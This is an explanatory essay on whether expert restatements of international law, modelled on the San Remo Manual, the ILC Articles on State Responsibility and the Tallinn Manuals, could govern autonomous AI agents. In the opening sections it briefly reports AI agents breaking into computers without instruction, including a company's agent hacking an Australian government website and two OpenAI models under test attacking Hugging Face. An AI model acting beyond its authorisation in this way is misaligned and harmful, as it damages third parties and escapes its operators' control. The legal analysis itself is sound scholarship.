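# Expert restatements of existing law as a route to governing autonomous AI agents

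## What a restatement of law is, and why AI agents raise the question

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting in computer systems or in the world with little human direction. Some agents can write and run code, so an agent that goes wrong in one country can break into a computer in another without anyone ordering it to. No treaty allocates responsibility between states when this happens. Tsvetelina van Benthem, in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, lists several break-ins that American companies' AI agents have already carried out, including a hack of an Australian government website that no one had instructed.

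When a new technology raises legal questions, international lawyers often write an expert restatement, a text in which a group of them sets out how they think existing law applies to the technology. They act in their own name, and the text is not binding. Most restatements consist of short, numbered black-letter rules, each followed by a commentary that records the reasons and the disagreements. The best known are the Tallinn Manuals on cyber operations (2013 and 2017), which many governments consult when they work out their own views. Whether the method could also work for AI agents depends on what experts can achieve in a legal system that only states can change.

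### What counts as an agent

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines one broadly as software that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there, such as fetching a web page or clicking a button. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of systems already in use, has a narrower definition. A system must be able to do most of its tasks independently, though it may still turn to a person for critical decisions, and it must be able to pursue a high-level objective, such as "make money", by breaking it into smaller goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses a definition from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who describe complex goal-directed action across several domains "with limited external control".

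This limited control creates legal problems because the law usually assigns responsibility to a person or an institution that acted, gave the order or held the controls. Autonomy also comes in degrees and varies with the setting. One company may supervise a model closely while another leaves the same model to run all night. A new rule that applied only to "autonomous" agents would need a cut-off, and researchers do not agree on one. Existing rules avoid this problem because they apply to the conduct of people and states and need no definition of an agent.

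### Where international law comes from

There is no world legislature. Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, lists treaties, custom and general principles of law as what the Court applies. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and needs both a general practice of states and a belief among them that the law requires the practice (*opinio juris*). Nearly every government rolls out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but this is not customary law because none thinks the law requires it. General principles are mostly ideas that national legal systems have in common, such as good faith.

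Paragraph (d) of the same article adds court decisions and the "teachings of the most highly qualified publicists", meaning legal scholars, as "subsidiary means for the determination of rules of law". An expert restatement falls into this category, so it is evidence of what the law is but cannot create law. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law, has been working out what the phrase means. Its drafting committee wrote in *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) that subsidiary means "are not a source of international law". A United Nations report on custom explains that a national court's judgments can count both as a subsidiary means and as state practice. A manual by private experts is not state practice, so it ranks below those judgments in this respect.

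The International Court of Justice rarely cites scholars. In his United Nations (2025) report, Charles Jalloh, the Commission's special rapporteur on subsidiary means, relays one count in which the Court's main judgments and opinions cited teachings on seven occasions over about seventy years and more than 155 cases. The figure probably understates scholars' influence, since governments use scholarship heavily in their pleadings and individual judges cite it more freely in separate opinions.

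The Commission's draft criteria for how much weight a text deserves include the quality of its reasoning, how representative the experts are, how far they agree and how states have received the work. For expert bodies, the draft adds further criteria, including the method they followed and how the experts were chosen. A text by a dozen like-minded professors from two countries would do badly on these criteria, even if it were thoroughly sourced.

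### Restating law and making it

A restatement of law reports the rule as it stands, whereas a proposal argues for what the rule ought to be. The Statute of the UN International Law Commission similarly distinguishes codification, which precisely words rules that extensive practice already supports, from progressive development, which drafts rules for subjects that states have not regulated or where practice is thin. *The UN International Law Commission and Customary International Law* (Wood, 2020) examines that distinction and the related one between law as it is and law as it should be.

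The distinction between restating law and making it is clear in principle but hard to apply when an old rule meets a new fact. Take the rule that armies may not attack civilian objects. For most of the rule's history, an object was something tangible, such as a house or a bridge. Now suppose that a wartime cyber operation erases a city's land records without damaging any machines. Lawyers may disagree about whether data is an object, and therefore whether the operation broke the rule, yet those on either side can honestly claim to restate the law. But few if any states had this case in mind when they accepted the rule, and whichever reading prevails will give the law an answer that it did not clearly have before.

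The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* that identifying a customary rule "cannot always be considered in isolation from formation". Oyarzábal (2025), in *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law*, reports that its members faced the same difficulty in 2025, when one proposal would have weighed an expert body's work by how far it seeks to state existing law. Some members objected that not every expert body tries to do so, and the drafting committee left the point for the commentary. In practice, readers have to separate well-grounded rules from aspirational ones, and the same manual may contain both.

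Experts cannot close that gap by saying that they only restate the law. Michael Schmitt, who directed both Tallinn projects, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict) that only states authoritatively make and interpret international law, and that the law becomes clear when enough of them adopt an interpretation. A restatement therefore settles a question only if states accept its answer and use it.

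That is a demanding test. Schmitt rightly counts it as influence when a group of experts is the first to notice a problem, but noticing a problem does not resolve it. A citation is also weak evidence, because a government may borrow a manual's vocabulary or pick a minority view from the commentary that suits it. A government that applies the experts' answer even when it is inconvenient would be better evidence.

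### Oxford 1880 and San Remo 1994

The method is much older than computers. The Institute of International Law, a private learned society, adopted a manual called *The Laws of War on Land* at Oxford in September 1880, six years after a conference in Brussels produced a draft code that governments never ratified. According to the preface, the Institute did not propose a treaty because one might be premature, or at least very difficult to obtain. It instead offered governments a basis for national legislation, attached short reasons to the articles and said that it had sought no innovations. There is some reason to doubt that last claim, because the same preface speaks of principles that it would be well to "make obligatory", which would be unnecessary if they were already binding.

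Only Argentina and Serbia adopted the manual as national legislation. Its influence came through treaties. States annexed regulations on land warfare to the conventions they concluded at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, and Davis, in *Working Memoranda*, traces those regulations "in great part" to the Oxford text. The Nuremberg Tribunal and the International Court of Justice later recognised the Hague Regulations as customary law. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the manual. Its ban on bombarding undefended places reappears in the Hague Regulations, but the ban was already in the Brussels draft, and Davis also stresses how much all these texts drew on the code that Francis Lieber wrote for the Union army in the American Civil War. Many of the Oxford answers did become settled law, but only after states had put them in a treaty.

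The San Remo Manual on naval warfare is the model for most recent restatements. Arne Willy Dahl (2026), who took part in the project, describes how the manual was made, partly from memory, in a policy brief on international military manuals. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo, Italy, launched the project in 1988, and experts met yearly from 1989 to 1994. Rapporteurs circulated papers with proposed rules, other experts commented, and "mini-rapporteurs", typically one for each chapter, summarised the comments and suggested adjustments. A separate group of eight wrote the explanations accompanying the rules. The manual lists 57 participants and 95 associated experts and observers, though only about a dozen formed the core.

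A foreword to the manual openly describes it as a restatement "together with some progressive development". The British and Canadian military manuals rely heavily on it, according to Schmitt's Lieber Institute essay, and a lecturer at the Norwegian Naval Academy told Dahl that cadets there train on it.

Some rules in the San Remo Manual remain unsettled, even though governments have shared it as a reference work for decades. The manual states that a blockade is unlawful if it does excessive damage to the civilian population. This can be read as extending the principle of proportionality in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, to a situation that the treaty does not strictly cover. The Newport Manual, a competing text on naval warfare from 2023, disputes the blockade rule and describes two San Remo rules on the marine environment as aspirations with no basis in treaty or custom. In 2010,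 when Israel seized ships trying to break its blockade of Gaza, the Israeli government cited the San Remo Manual in its defence, and a UN fact-finding mission cited it to support a finding that the seizure was illegal.

Dahl connects the recent run of manuals with what he calls "treaty fatigue". Apart from two treaties that he regards as special cases, states have adopted no new treaty on the law of armed conflict since 2008, and most of the modern manuals date from after that year. He also thinks that a rule with a weak basis can become custom if states follow it in practice and write it into their own military manuals. If he is right, when an expert group presents a proposal as existing law, states may later make it law.

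### When a state has to answer for harm

A state is responsible for conduct that is legally attributable to it and that breaches an obligation it owes. The International Law Commission set out the general rules in articles it completed in 2001. A responsible state has to stop the violation and repair the harm. Legal attribution, the test for treating conduct as a state's own, differs from technical attribution, the work of finding out who did something. Investigators may trace an intrusion to one company's servers without knowing whether any state is responsible.

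International law does not directly bind companies, as the Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* points out, though national law can. After two OpenAI models under test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, American lawyers were soon considering whether negligence or strict liability applied, as eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) recounts. But an injured state seeking redress from another state under international law must show that the other state itself broke an obligation.

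Due diligence is one such obligation. It requires a state to take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from using its territory to harm the rights of other states. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says the duty "arguably" covers the AI agents that a state allows companies to develop and deploy. That qualification is fair, because states still disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace.

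How these rules apply to an AI agent depends on who ran it and who, if anyone, intended the harm. The first case is an agent run by a state. In the EJIL: Talk! post, Van Benthem imagines a government whose defensive AI carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Attributing the operation to the state looks manageable, since the government chose to use the system. Establishing a breach is harder, because it is unclear whether violating the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* observes that most of the debate has concerned autonomous weapons, with little attention to other military uses of AI, so earlier scholarship offers limited help.

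In the Hugging Face case, a private company's agent acted without instruction and no government was involved, so attribution to a state will normally fail and an injured state has to rely on due diligence instead. A Just Security article says generally that the actions of AI agents are "not directly attributable to a state", which fits a company's agent much better than a ministry's. It adds that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and that what agents do may be unpredictable. But foreseeability is becoming easier to show. The law professor Ryan Calo, speaking of American lawsuits, told AFP that it should not be hard to prove now that such incidents have begun to happen, and an injured state could make the same argument.

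An outsider may also misuse a company's agent, for example by using a coding assistant to write malware. Here a human being did intend the harm. If that person works for a government or takes its orders, the usual rules of attribution apply and the agent is little more than a tool. If not, the injured state must again rely on the duty of due diligence and decide which state to hold to it. An agent's home state can be the one where a company develops it, the one from which somebody operates it or the one that hosts it. If an American company develops a model, a customer in Singapore operates it and a data centre in Ireland hosts it, the United States can regulate how the developer tests the model, Singapore can act against the customer, and Ireland can have the servers switched off. A complaint about due diligence has to identify which of them failed to take a step that was within its power.

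## The articles on state responsibility: an expert text that courts and states rely on

The most successful restatement in international law came from a UN body rather than a private group. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out, in the usual form of rules with commentary, 59 articles on when a state has to answer for a breach of international law and what it then owes. The Articles are not a treaty and are not binding in themselves, but courts and foreign ministries routinely rely on them, above all to decide whose conduct counts as the state's.

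### Forty-five years of drafting

*Encoding the law of State responsibility with courage and resolve* (Paddeu and Tams, 2022) describes an earlier attempt that failed. In 1930, representatives of 42 states met at a League of Nations conference in The Hague to write a convention on responsibility for harm to foreigners. They gave up after about four years of preparation and four weeks of talks, having adopted ten articles.

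The Commission began its own work in 1956 and nearly failed in the same way. Its first special rapporteur (the member who drafts texts for the others to debate), F. V. García Amador of Cuba, also concentrated on injuries to foreigners. James Crawford, the last of the five rapporteurs, recalls in his introduction to the Articles that the Commission barely discussed García Amador's six reports. Some members wanted to limit the topic to the protection of nationals abroad, while others thought the rules on that subject were outdated.

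In 1962 a subcommittee under Roberto Ago of Italy proposed that the Commission leave aside what states owe one another, which differs from treaty to treaty, and draft only the rules that apply once somebody alleges a breach of any obligation. International lawyers call the obligations primary rules, such as the duty to protect a foreign embassy. They call the general rules on breach secondary rules, such as the rule that a police officer's conduct counts as the state's. This change let governments that disagreed about the rights of foreign investors work on the same text. Scholars and courts were citing Ago's articles on attribution long before the project ended.

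The Commission did not adopt a complete first draft until 1996. That draft still contained an article on "international crimes" of states, with a footnote listing milder alternatives to the word "crime". Crawford took the text through a second reading, in which the Commission dropped the concept of international crimes. Alain Pellet (2001), a member of the Commission, records that it adopted the draft by consensus on 31 May 2001. Paddeu and Tams count 34 reports by rapporteurs over 45 years.

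That December the UN General Assembly annexed the Articles to a resolution in which it "took note" of them and commended them to governments. It left open whether to turn them into a treaty, and governments have still not decided.

### Much cited, never adopted

Since 2007, the United Nations has published compilations of decisions that cite the Articles. The latest is the UN Secretary-General's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025). The United Nations' *Materials on the responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts* (2023) records 453 instances up to 31 January 2022 in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles or their commentaries. The count starts in 1973, so it includes citations of unfinished drafts. The citations range from the basis of a ruling to a passing footnote.

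The International Court of Justice cites the Articles less consistently than their reputation suggests. Paddeu and Tams found citations in 13 of the 38 decisions since 2001 that raised questions of responsibility, though they also see the Articles' structure and vocabulary in the Court's other decisions. Thirteen decisions in two decades is still a lot for one text, given how rarely the Court cites scholars.

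Governments debated a treaty again in October and November 2025 in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. According to the committee's official summary, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, supporters argued that negotiating a treaty would include all states on equal terms and make the law more certain. Several wanted a treaty to add procedures for settling disputes, partly to prevent abuse of the rules. Some delegations suggested that the Assembly could adopt the Articles as a declaration, which would confirm their authority without reopening the text.

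Opponents of a convention feared that states would damage the rules by negotiating over them. The American delegate said in the US Mission to the UN's *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) that some articles go beyond existing custom and that a conference could lead states to redraft or question articles they already accept. The UK Mission to the UN's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) describes the Articles as partly codification and partly proposals for progressive development, and expresses doubt that a convention is worth the risk when courts and governments already use the text widely.

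Neither delegation mentioned that this position is also convenient for governments, which can invoke an unadopted article as custom when they like the rule and call it progressive development when they do not. But the risk of a treaty is real. If a conference rejected an article, or if few states ratified the resulting treaty, a state accused of wrongdoing could argue that the rule had never been law. A treaty might therefore unsettle answers that courts already apply, whereas the Oxford manual of 1880 needed a treaty before most of its answers became settled.

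In 2022, United Nations press officers described an "ongoing stalemate" over a treaty based on the Articles. The General Assembly's latest resolution, dated 15 December 2025 in the UN Sixth Committee's *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*, again commends the Articles to governments and puts off the question of a treaty until 2028.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The conduct of private citizens and companies is attributable to a state only if one of the articles on attribution makes it so. The International Law Commission explains that this limit exists partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Five of the articles on attribution matter most here.

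Article 4 covers state organs, the people and bodies that make up the state, such as ministries, legislatures, courts, soldiers and the police. It applies to organs of any rank, and to those of a federation's constituent units as well as its central government. When Germany tried to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand in 1999, the International Court of Justice held that Arizona's governor had to respect the international commitments of the United States. Article 4 does not cover an official's private acts. In the *Mallén* case, arbitrators considered two acts by one official and attributed to the state only the one committed in his official capacity.

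Article 5 extends attribution to bodies outside the state that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A private security firm that runs a prison is an example, because its guards can detain and discipline people. Attribution covers only such a company's use of governmental authority. If a railway company has police powers, an arrest by its officers is an act of the state, but selling tickets is not. Neither public ownership nor a government licence to do business is decisive. The Commission calls the bodies covered by Article 5 "a narrow category".

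Under Article 7, a state remains responsible when its organs, or the bodies that Article 5 covers, exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. Nobody had authorised this, but a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that came with it. Spain had given a reason for such a rule in 1898, when it pointed out that victims usually have no practical way to prove whether an official was following orders.

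Article 8 covers private people who in fact act for a state without any legal power to do so. Their conduct is attributable to the state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the law. A government that sends "volunteers" to carry out a mission in a neighbouring country is responsible for that mission. If it gives private people lawful instructions, however, it does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. This is a major difference from Article 7, and it makes the distinction between an official and a contractor important.

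Article 11 attributes conduct to a state that later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice held that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Governments often express approval of what private people have done, but approval alone is not enough, and the Commission requires a clear sign that the state is making the conduct its own.

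### How much control is enough

Article 8 uses the word "control" but does not specify how much control is required. Most arguments about militias, proxies and hackers are about that threshold, and two international courts have set different ones.

The stricter test, "effective control", comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and Nicaragua wanted the Court to attribute all their conduct to the United States. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses in general. Even general control over a force that depended heavily on American help was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the contras committed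 abuses.

The Appeals Chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disagreed in *Tadić*, a 1999 judgment on a Bosnian Serb defendant. It did not think every case required such a high threshold. For the forces in that case, "overall control" was enough, meaning that the state had not only financed and equipped them but also helped plan and supervise their military operations.

Suppose a government pays and arms a militia and helps plan its campaign. One night a militia unit massacres the people of a village, and nobody in the government ordered it or knew of it. Under the overall control test, the massacre is attributable to the government because of its role in the campaign as a whole. Under the effective control test, it is attributable only if the government controlled the operation in which the killings took place.

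The Commission did not choose firmly between the tests in 2001. It observed that *Tadić* concerned an individual's criminal responsibility, and that the tribunal had needed the test to decide whether the armed conflict was international. But it also wrote that the necessary degree of control had to be assessed in each case.

The International Court of Justice was much firmer in its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment. Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in 1995. The Court treated Article 8 as customary law and read it in light of *Nicaragua*, so Bosnia had to show that Serbia exercised effective control over, or gave instructions for, each operation in which the violations occurred. The judges accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for classifying a conflict, but thought it stretched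 the link between a state and private wrongdoers too far for deciding state responsibility. They did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but they held that Serbia had broken its own obligation to prevent it.

Effective control is therefore the safer statement of the law on state responsibility, but it lets a government pay for a group, equip it and benefit from its work, then escape attribution by keeping out of the details. The injured state must also prove control over a particular operation, and the other government is likely to hold most of the evidence.

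### Fault depends on the rule

A state is responsible only if the conduct attributed to it also breaches one of its obligations. The Articles contain no general requirement that the state intended harm or was careless. Unless the obligation itself includes a mental element, the Commission writes, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". The Articles also contain no general requirement of damage. A state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaks its promise by not enacting it, even if nobody loses anything.

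Particular obligations may also require intent or knowledge. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did nothing to warn other states. The Articles therefore cannot settle van Benthem's question whether a violation of sovereignty requires intent, because it concerns the content of a primary rule.

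The Commission wrote in its 2001 commentary that behind every act of a state there must be a person or group who did something or failed to do it. This has become more awkward since then, because it is open to dispute when a government's software acts without anybody's knowledge.

### A law built for two states and one wrong

In the spring of 2026, academics met at the University of Bristol to discuss whether the law of state responsibility still works. Their papers led to a symposium in November on *Völkerrechtsblog*, an international law blog. Allinson (2026) writes in *State Responsibility in Crisis*, the introduction to the series, that the law "was built for a world that no longer exists". It grew out of disputes in which one state injured another by an identifiable act. Allinson contrasts such disputes with wars involving coalitions, private contractors, cyber operations and AI-supported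 systems, and with climate change, where harm builds up from many sources over a long time. Violeta Moreno-Lax, the keynote speaker, described three linked crises, concerning actors, conduct and harm.

Butz (2026) discusses the problem of diffuse causes in *Of Structures and Actors*, on the same blog. People die because relief does not reach them, because a donor cuts an aid programme or because pollution goes unregulated for decades, and often no single act can be identified as the cause.

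The criticism is strongest on private actors. The attribution rules are exhaustive, so unless states have agreed otherwise, the conduct of a powerful company acting for itself is not attributed to any state, however much harm it does. The Articles are more flexible on diffuse harm than the talk of crisis suggests. Several acts and omissions can together make up a breach, and more than one state can be responsible for the same conduct. By the Commission's account, claims based on omissions are at least as numerous as those based on acts, though a claimant relying on an omission needs an obligation that required the state to act.

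Friškovec (2026), in *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations*, which closes the series, reports that several contributors focused on vaguely worded primary rules, while others concentrated on causation or on non-state actors. They disagreed about how well the law handles these problems. If the main problem is vague obligations, a looser test of attribution would not fix it, because governments would be answerable for more private conduct without knowing what they had to do to prevent it. For most harm caused by a private company's AI agent, the relevant obligation would be due diligence.

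The Commission has returned to only part of the subject. It is studying compensation under Article 36, and its special rapporteur, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, produced a first report in 2026.

### What a private group would lack

A UN mandate gave the Articles a standing that a few professors could not have claimed. The mandate cannot fully explain the Articles' success, because the 1930 conference failed even though it had the backing of the League of Nations and governments did the negotiating themselves. Ago's decision to leave out the primary rules removed much of what governments disagreed about. It probably also helped that states did not have to sign a treaty.

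Governments had many chances to object before the Articles were finished. The UK Mission to the UN attributes the Articles' influence to the drafters' wide consultations and the care they took to reflect states' positions. In the 1990s, for example, the Commission asked whether it mattered for attribution that a state organ's act was commercial, and every government that answered in the Sixth Committee said it did not. Governments had also unanimously told the organisers of the failed conference that a state must answer for its organs, and the Commission cited those replies some seventy years later in support of Article 4.

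Courts began to adopt the rules before the Commission had finished them. In 1999 the International Court of Justice referred to the draft article on state organs when it called the rule customary, and the Commission then quoted the Court in its commentary. Similarly, the Commission drew on *Nicaragua* to explain Article 8, on control, and the Court later relied on Article 8 in *Bosnian Genocide*. The articles' authority is partly circular, but the judges could have rejected the rule in each case.

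A private group can send its drafts to governments and hope that courts will cite the result, but it has no mandate from states, no committee in which governments regularly respond to its work and no General Assembly to commend the text. It can finish much sooner than the Commission did, but on a new technology it would have far less existing law to restate. The Commission could support Article 4 with arbitral awards going back to 1871, while experts on AI agents would have no comparable body of decisions and would have to reason from cases about soldiers, police officers and rebels.

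## How the Tallinn Manuals on cyber operations were written

Experts wrote the Tallinn Manuals without a mandate from states and with hardly any cases about computers to draw on, but their timing was good. In April 2007, during a dispute with Russia over moving a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, attackers flooded Estonian computer systems with traffic. *The Tallinn Manuals and the Making of the International Law* (Tanodomdej, 2019) reports that the attacks disabled parliament's email server, the country's card payments and cash machines, and the websites of every ministry, two major banks and several political parties.

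Estonia blamed the Kremlin for the attacks, though its defence minister later admitted that he could not be certain any Russian agency had managed them. Russia refused to help Estonian prosecutors investigate. A student in Tallinn, fined about $1,640 in January 2008, was the only person Estonia had convicted by then. If the other attackers were patriots acting on their own, their conduct was probably not attributable to Russia. It was also unclear whether taking a country's banks offline was a use of force, or even broke any rule of international law.

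The US Naval War College held the first major legal conference on cyber operations in 1999, but international lawyers shifted their attention to terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Schmitt recalls in his Lieber Institute essay that in 2009 there was almost no serious scholarship on the subject and states had barely considered it. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that by October 2026, 37 states had published official statements, known as national positions, of how they read international law on cyber operations.

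The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn set out to fill this gap. Estonia had proposed the centre in 2004 and founded it with six other countries in May 2008. According to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, NATO accredits the centre, but its member nations fund it and it is outside NATO's command structure. Some newspapers nevertheless called the first manual a NATO manual. Both editions carry a disclaimer that they express only their authors' views, and Schmitt writes that nobody at the centre tried to influence the conclusions. A sponsor can still shape a text, however, because it helps choose who writes it.

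### Unanimous rules, divided commentary

In September 2009 a small group met in Tallinn, decided that a manual was worth writing and sketched a table of contents. The centre then invited a larger International Group of Experts, with Schmitt as director. Tanodomdej counts 19 members. They included military and government lawyers, academics specialising in the law of war, and technical experts who kept the discussion realistic about what hackers can do.

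The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) describes how it was drafted. Each member of the expert group researched particular topics and proposed rules, with an outline of the commentary. Three teams then refined the combined draft and took their versions back to the full group, which held eight three-day meetings between 2010 and 2012. An editorial committee met another twelve times to check the commentary, and outside specialists reviewed the parts in their fields. The full group approved the final text in July 2012.

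NATO's Allied Command Transformation, US Cyber Command and the International Committee of the Red Cross sent observers, who joined in the discussions and the drafting but had no vote. A black-letter rule needed the agreement of every expert.

Schmitt acknowledges that some members wanted stricter or looser standards than the group adopted, and that each rule uses wording everyone could agree on. Where no treaty covered the point and there was too little state practice, the group deliberately wrote the rule broadly. Broad rules are easier to agree on but settle fewer questions, so much of what a government lawyer needs is in the commentary, where the experts could disagree.

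The commentary uses a kind of code for disagreement. Jensen (2018), a member of both expert groups, explains it in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*.

| Wording | Usual meaning | Example from the 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|
| "The majority" | The group split into a larger and a smaller camp | Cyber espionage carried out while physically present in another state violates its sovereignty |
| "Some of the Experts" | Several members, or a small minority | Before taking countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful), an injured state must try lawful unfriendly acts if they are likely to work |
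| "A few of the Experts" | One member, or sometimes two | A state that controls whether someone can exercise a right has control over that person as far as the right is concerned |
| "The Experts acknowledged a view" | The view exists, but no member held it | The premises of an embassy are inviolable without exception |

A reader who does not know the code could easily mistake one person's opinion for a school of thought.

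### What counts as an attack

Rule 92 of the 2017 edition, on cyber attacks in wartime, shows how the system works. Treaty law defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and restricts them to protect civilians. For instance, an army may not direct an attack at civilians and must take precautions to spare them. Those restrictions do not apply to a cyber operation that is not an attack.

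Under Rule 92, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. All the experts accepted this definition, but they disagreed about what counts as damage. Rain Liivoja lays out their positions in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026).

Suppose an army hacks the control system of an enemy power station. If the turbines burn out, every expert would call the operation an attack. If the turbines survive but engineers have to replace physical parts of the control system, the majority would still call it an attack, because they counted the need for new parts as damage. If the system stops working without any physical damage, only a minority would call it an attack. If the hackers erase the station's records while it continues to run, the operation is an attack only if data counts as an object, a disputed view that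 several states have adopted in recent years.

The experts could agree on Rule 92 because it left open cases such as switching off a power station without damaging it. A military lawyer advising on such an operation will find support in the manual both for calling it an attack and for concluding that it isn't one.

### From 95 rules to 154

The 2013 edition has 95 rules, nearly all of them about the use of force and armed conflict. The experts left out espionage, the theft of trade secrets and ordinary cybercrime because the law of war has little to do with them, though these are most of what governments face in cyberspace. Paul Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, wrote in Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* that the first manual was "of modest practical importance", since almost all conflict in cyberspace falls short of an armed attack.

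The centre started a second project in 2013. The result, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, came out in February 2017 with 154 rules and 638 pages. It revises the earlier rules on war and adds peacetime law, including sovereignty, jurisdiction, intervention in another state's affairs, human rights, and the law of the sea, air and space. Two of the new rules cover due diligence, and one chapter adapts the law of state responsibility to cyber operations, with separate rules on attributing the conduct of state organs and of private groups.

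No single group of experts on war could cover all this, so specialists in each field wrote the first drafts this time. Editors revised the drafts and sent them to outside reviewers. A new group of experts then worked through the text in three week-long sessions in 2015 and 2016.

Schmitt also makes a bolder claim for the second edition. In 2013, he conceded that to call every assertion in the manual an "incontrovertible restatement of international law would be an exaggeration". His introduction to *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* omits that sentence and describes the new edition as intended to be "an objective restatement of the lex lata", the law as it is. But he also admits there that states keep most of their cyber practice secret and have published few legal views, which makes it hard to identify any customary law specific to cyber operations.

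### Governments comment in private

States had little involvement in the first project. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry invited governments to The Hague to comment on working drafts, in what became known as the Hague Process. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations attended three two-day sessions. According to Jensen, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council took part. Rosenzweig reports that more than 35 states attended one meeting in 2015, most of them from outside NATO and the West, including Russia, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. A Dutch official told him that the Netherlands had used "its diplomatic channels to send out invitations". A research centre linked to NATO would probably have found it harder to get some of those governments to attend.

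Rebecca Ingber suggests in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* (2017) that government lawyers came because they could see that if states did not work out the rules themselves, private projects would keep outpacing them and might push the law in directions states did not want.

The experts often changed the text in response to comments, but they kept the final say. The sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This probably made the delegates franker, but it also means that outsiders cannot trace a change to a particular government or treat a delegation's silence as agreement. The Hague Process could make the manual better informed, but it left no public record of what states accepted, whereas governments' comments on the International Law Commission's drafts provide one.

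After publication, the Netherlands backed a training programme in which members of the expert group taught week-long courses on international cyber law to officials around the world. The idea came from Swiss-sponsored courses on an earlier manual about air and missile warfare. Schmitt says the teachers set out the interpretations a state could choose from in light of its interests, and did not promote the manual's findings. Canada, Singapore and Australia now also help train other governments in cyber law. Even when the teaching is neutral, officials taught this way learn the subject through the manual's categories, which may matter more than any particular rule for a small foreign ministry with no cyber lawyer of its own.

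### Who the experts were

The most common criticism concerns who wrote the first manual. Tanodomdej, a law lecturer in Bangkok, observes that its experts and observers came from a few Western countries, and that seven of the 19 experts, including the director, were from the United States. Nobody came from Russia, China, Iran or Israel, all of which reportedly conduct cyber operations. She argues that some rules show NATO's influence and overlook the practice of other states.

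The organisers responded by widening the second group. It included Zhixiong Huang of Wuhan University, Kazuhiro Nakatani of the University of Tokyo, Deborah Housen-Couriel of the University of Haifa and Kriangsak Kittichaisaree, a Thai member of the International Law Commission. Jensen adds that the group had a member from Belarus and gained specialists in human rights, space law and telecommunications. Most of the experts still came from Western countries.

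This reply has a gap. The second group wrote the peacetime rules, but members of the first group approved the changes to the older chapters on force and armed conflict. According to the introduction, those chapters represent only the first group's views. Tanodomdej's main example, the ban on the use of force, is in the chapters that the new members did not adopt.

Russian and Chinese objections are harder to document. Both governments had a reason to distrust the project's premise. In 2011 they had proposed a code of conduct on information security at the United Nations, and a manual that finds existing law sufficient weakens the case for new rules. Both sent lawyers to The Hague, but the sessions were confidential, so what they objected to there is not public. Huang's membership does not show China's position, since he spoke only for himself.

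### Human rights in thirty pages

Ingber criticizes the balance of the 2017 edition. Its chapter on human rights is about 30 pages long, while around half of the book deals with the law of war. The chapter begins by firmly stating that human rights law applies to cyber activities, but its rules are very general. Under Rule 35, for example, people essentially have the same rights online as elsewhere. The rules on war are much more specific and even include separate protection for the computers and data of military medical units.

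She worries that a government lawyer who finds a precise prohibition in one chapter and a vague statement in another may conclude that the vague one leaves the government free to do as it likes. The manual also lists human rights among the "specialised regimes", alongside the law of the sea and of outer space, as if they applied only in certain places.

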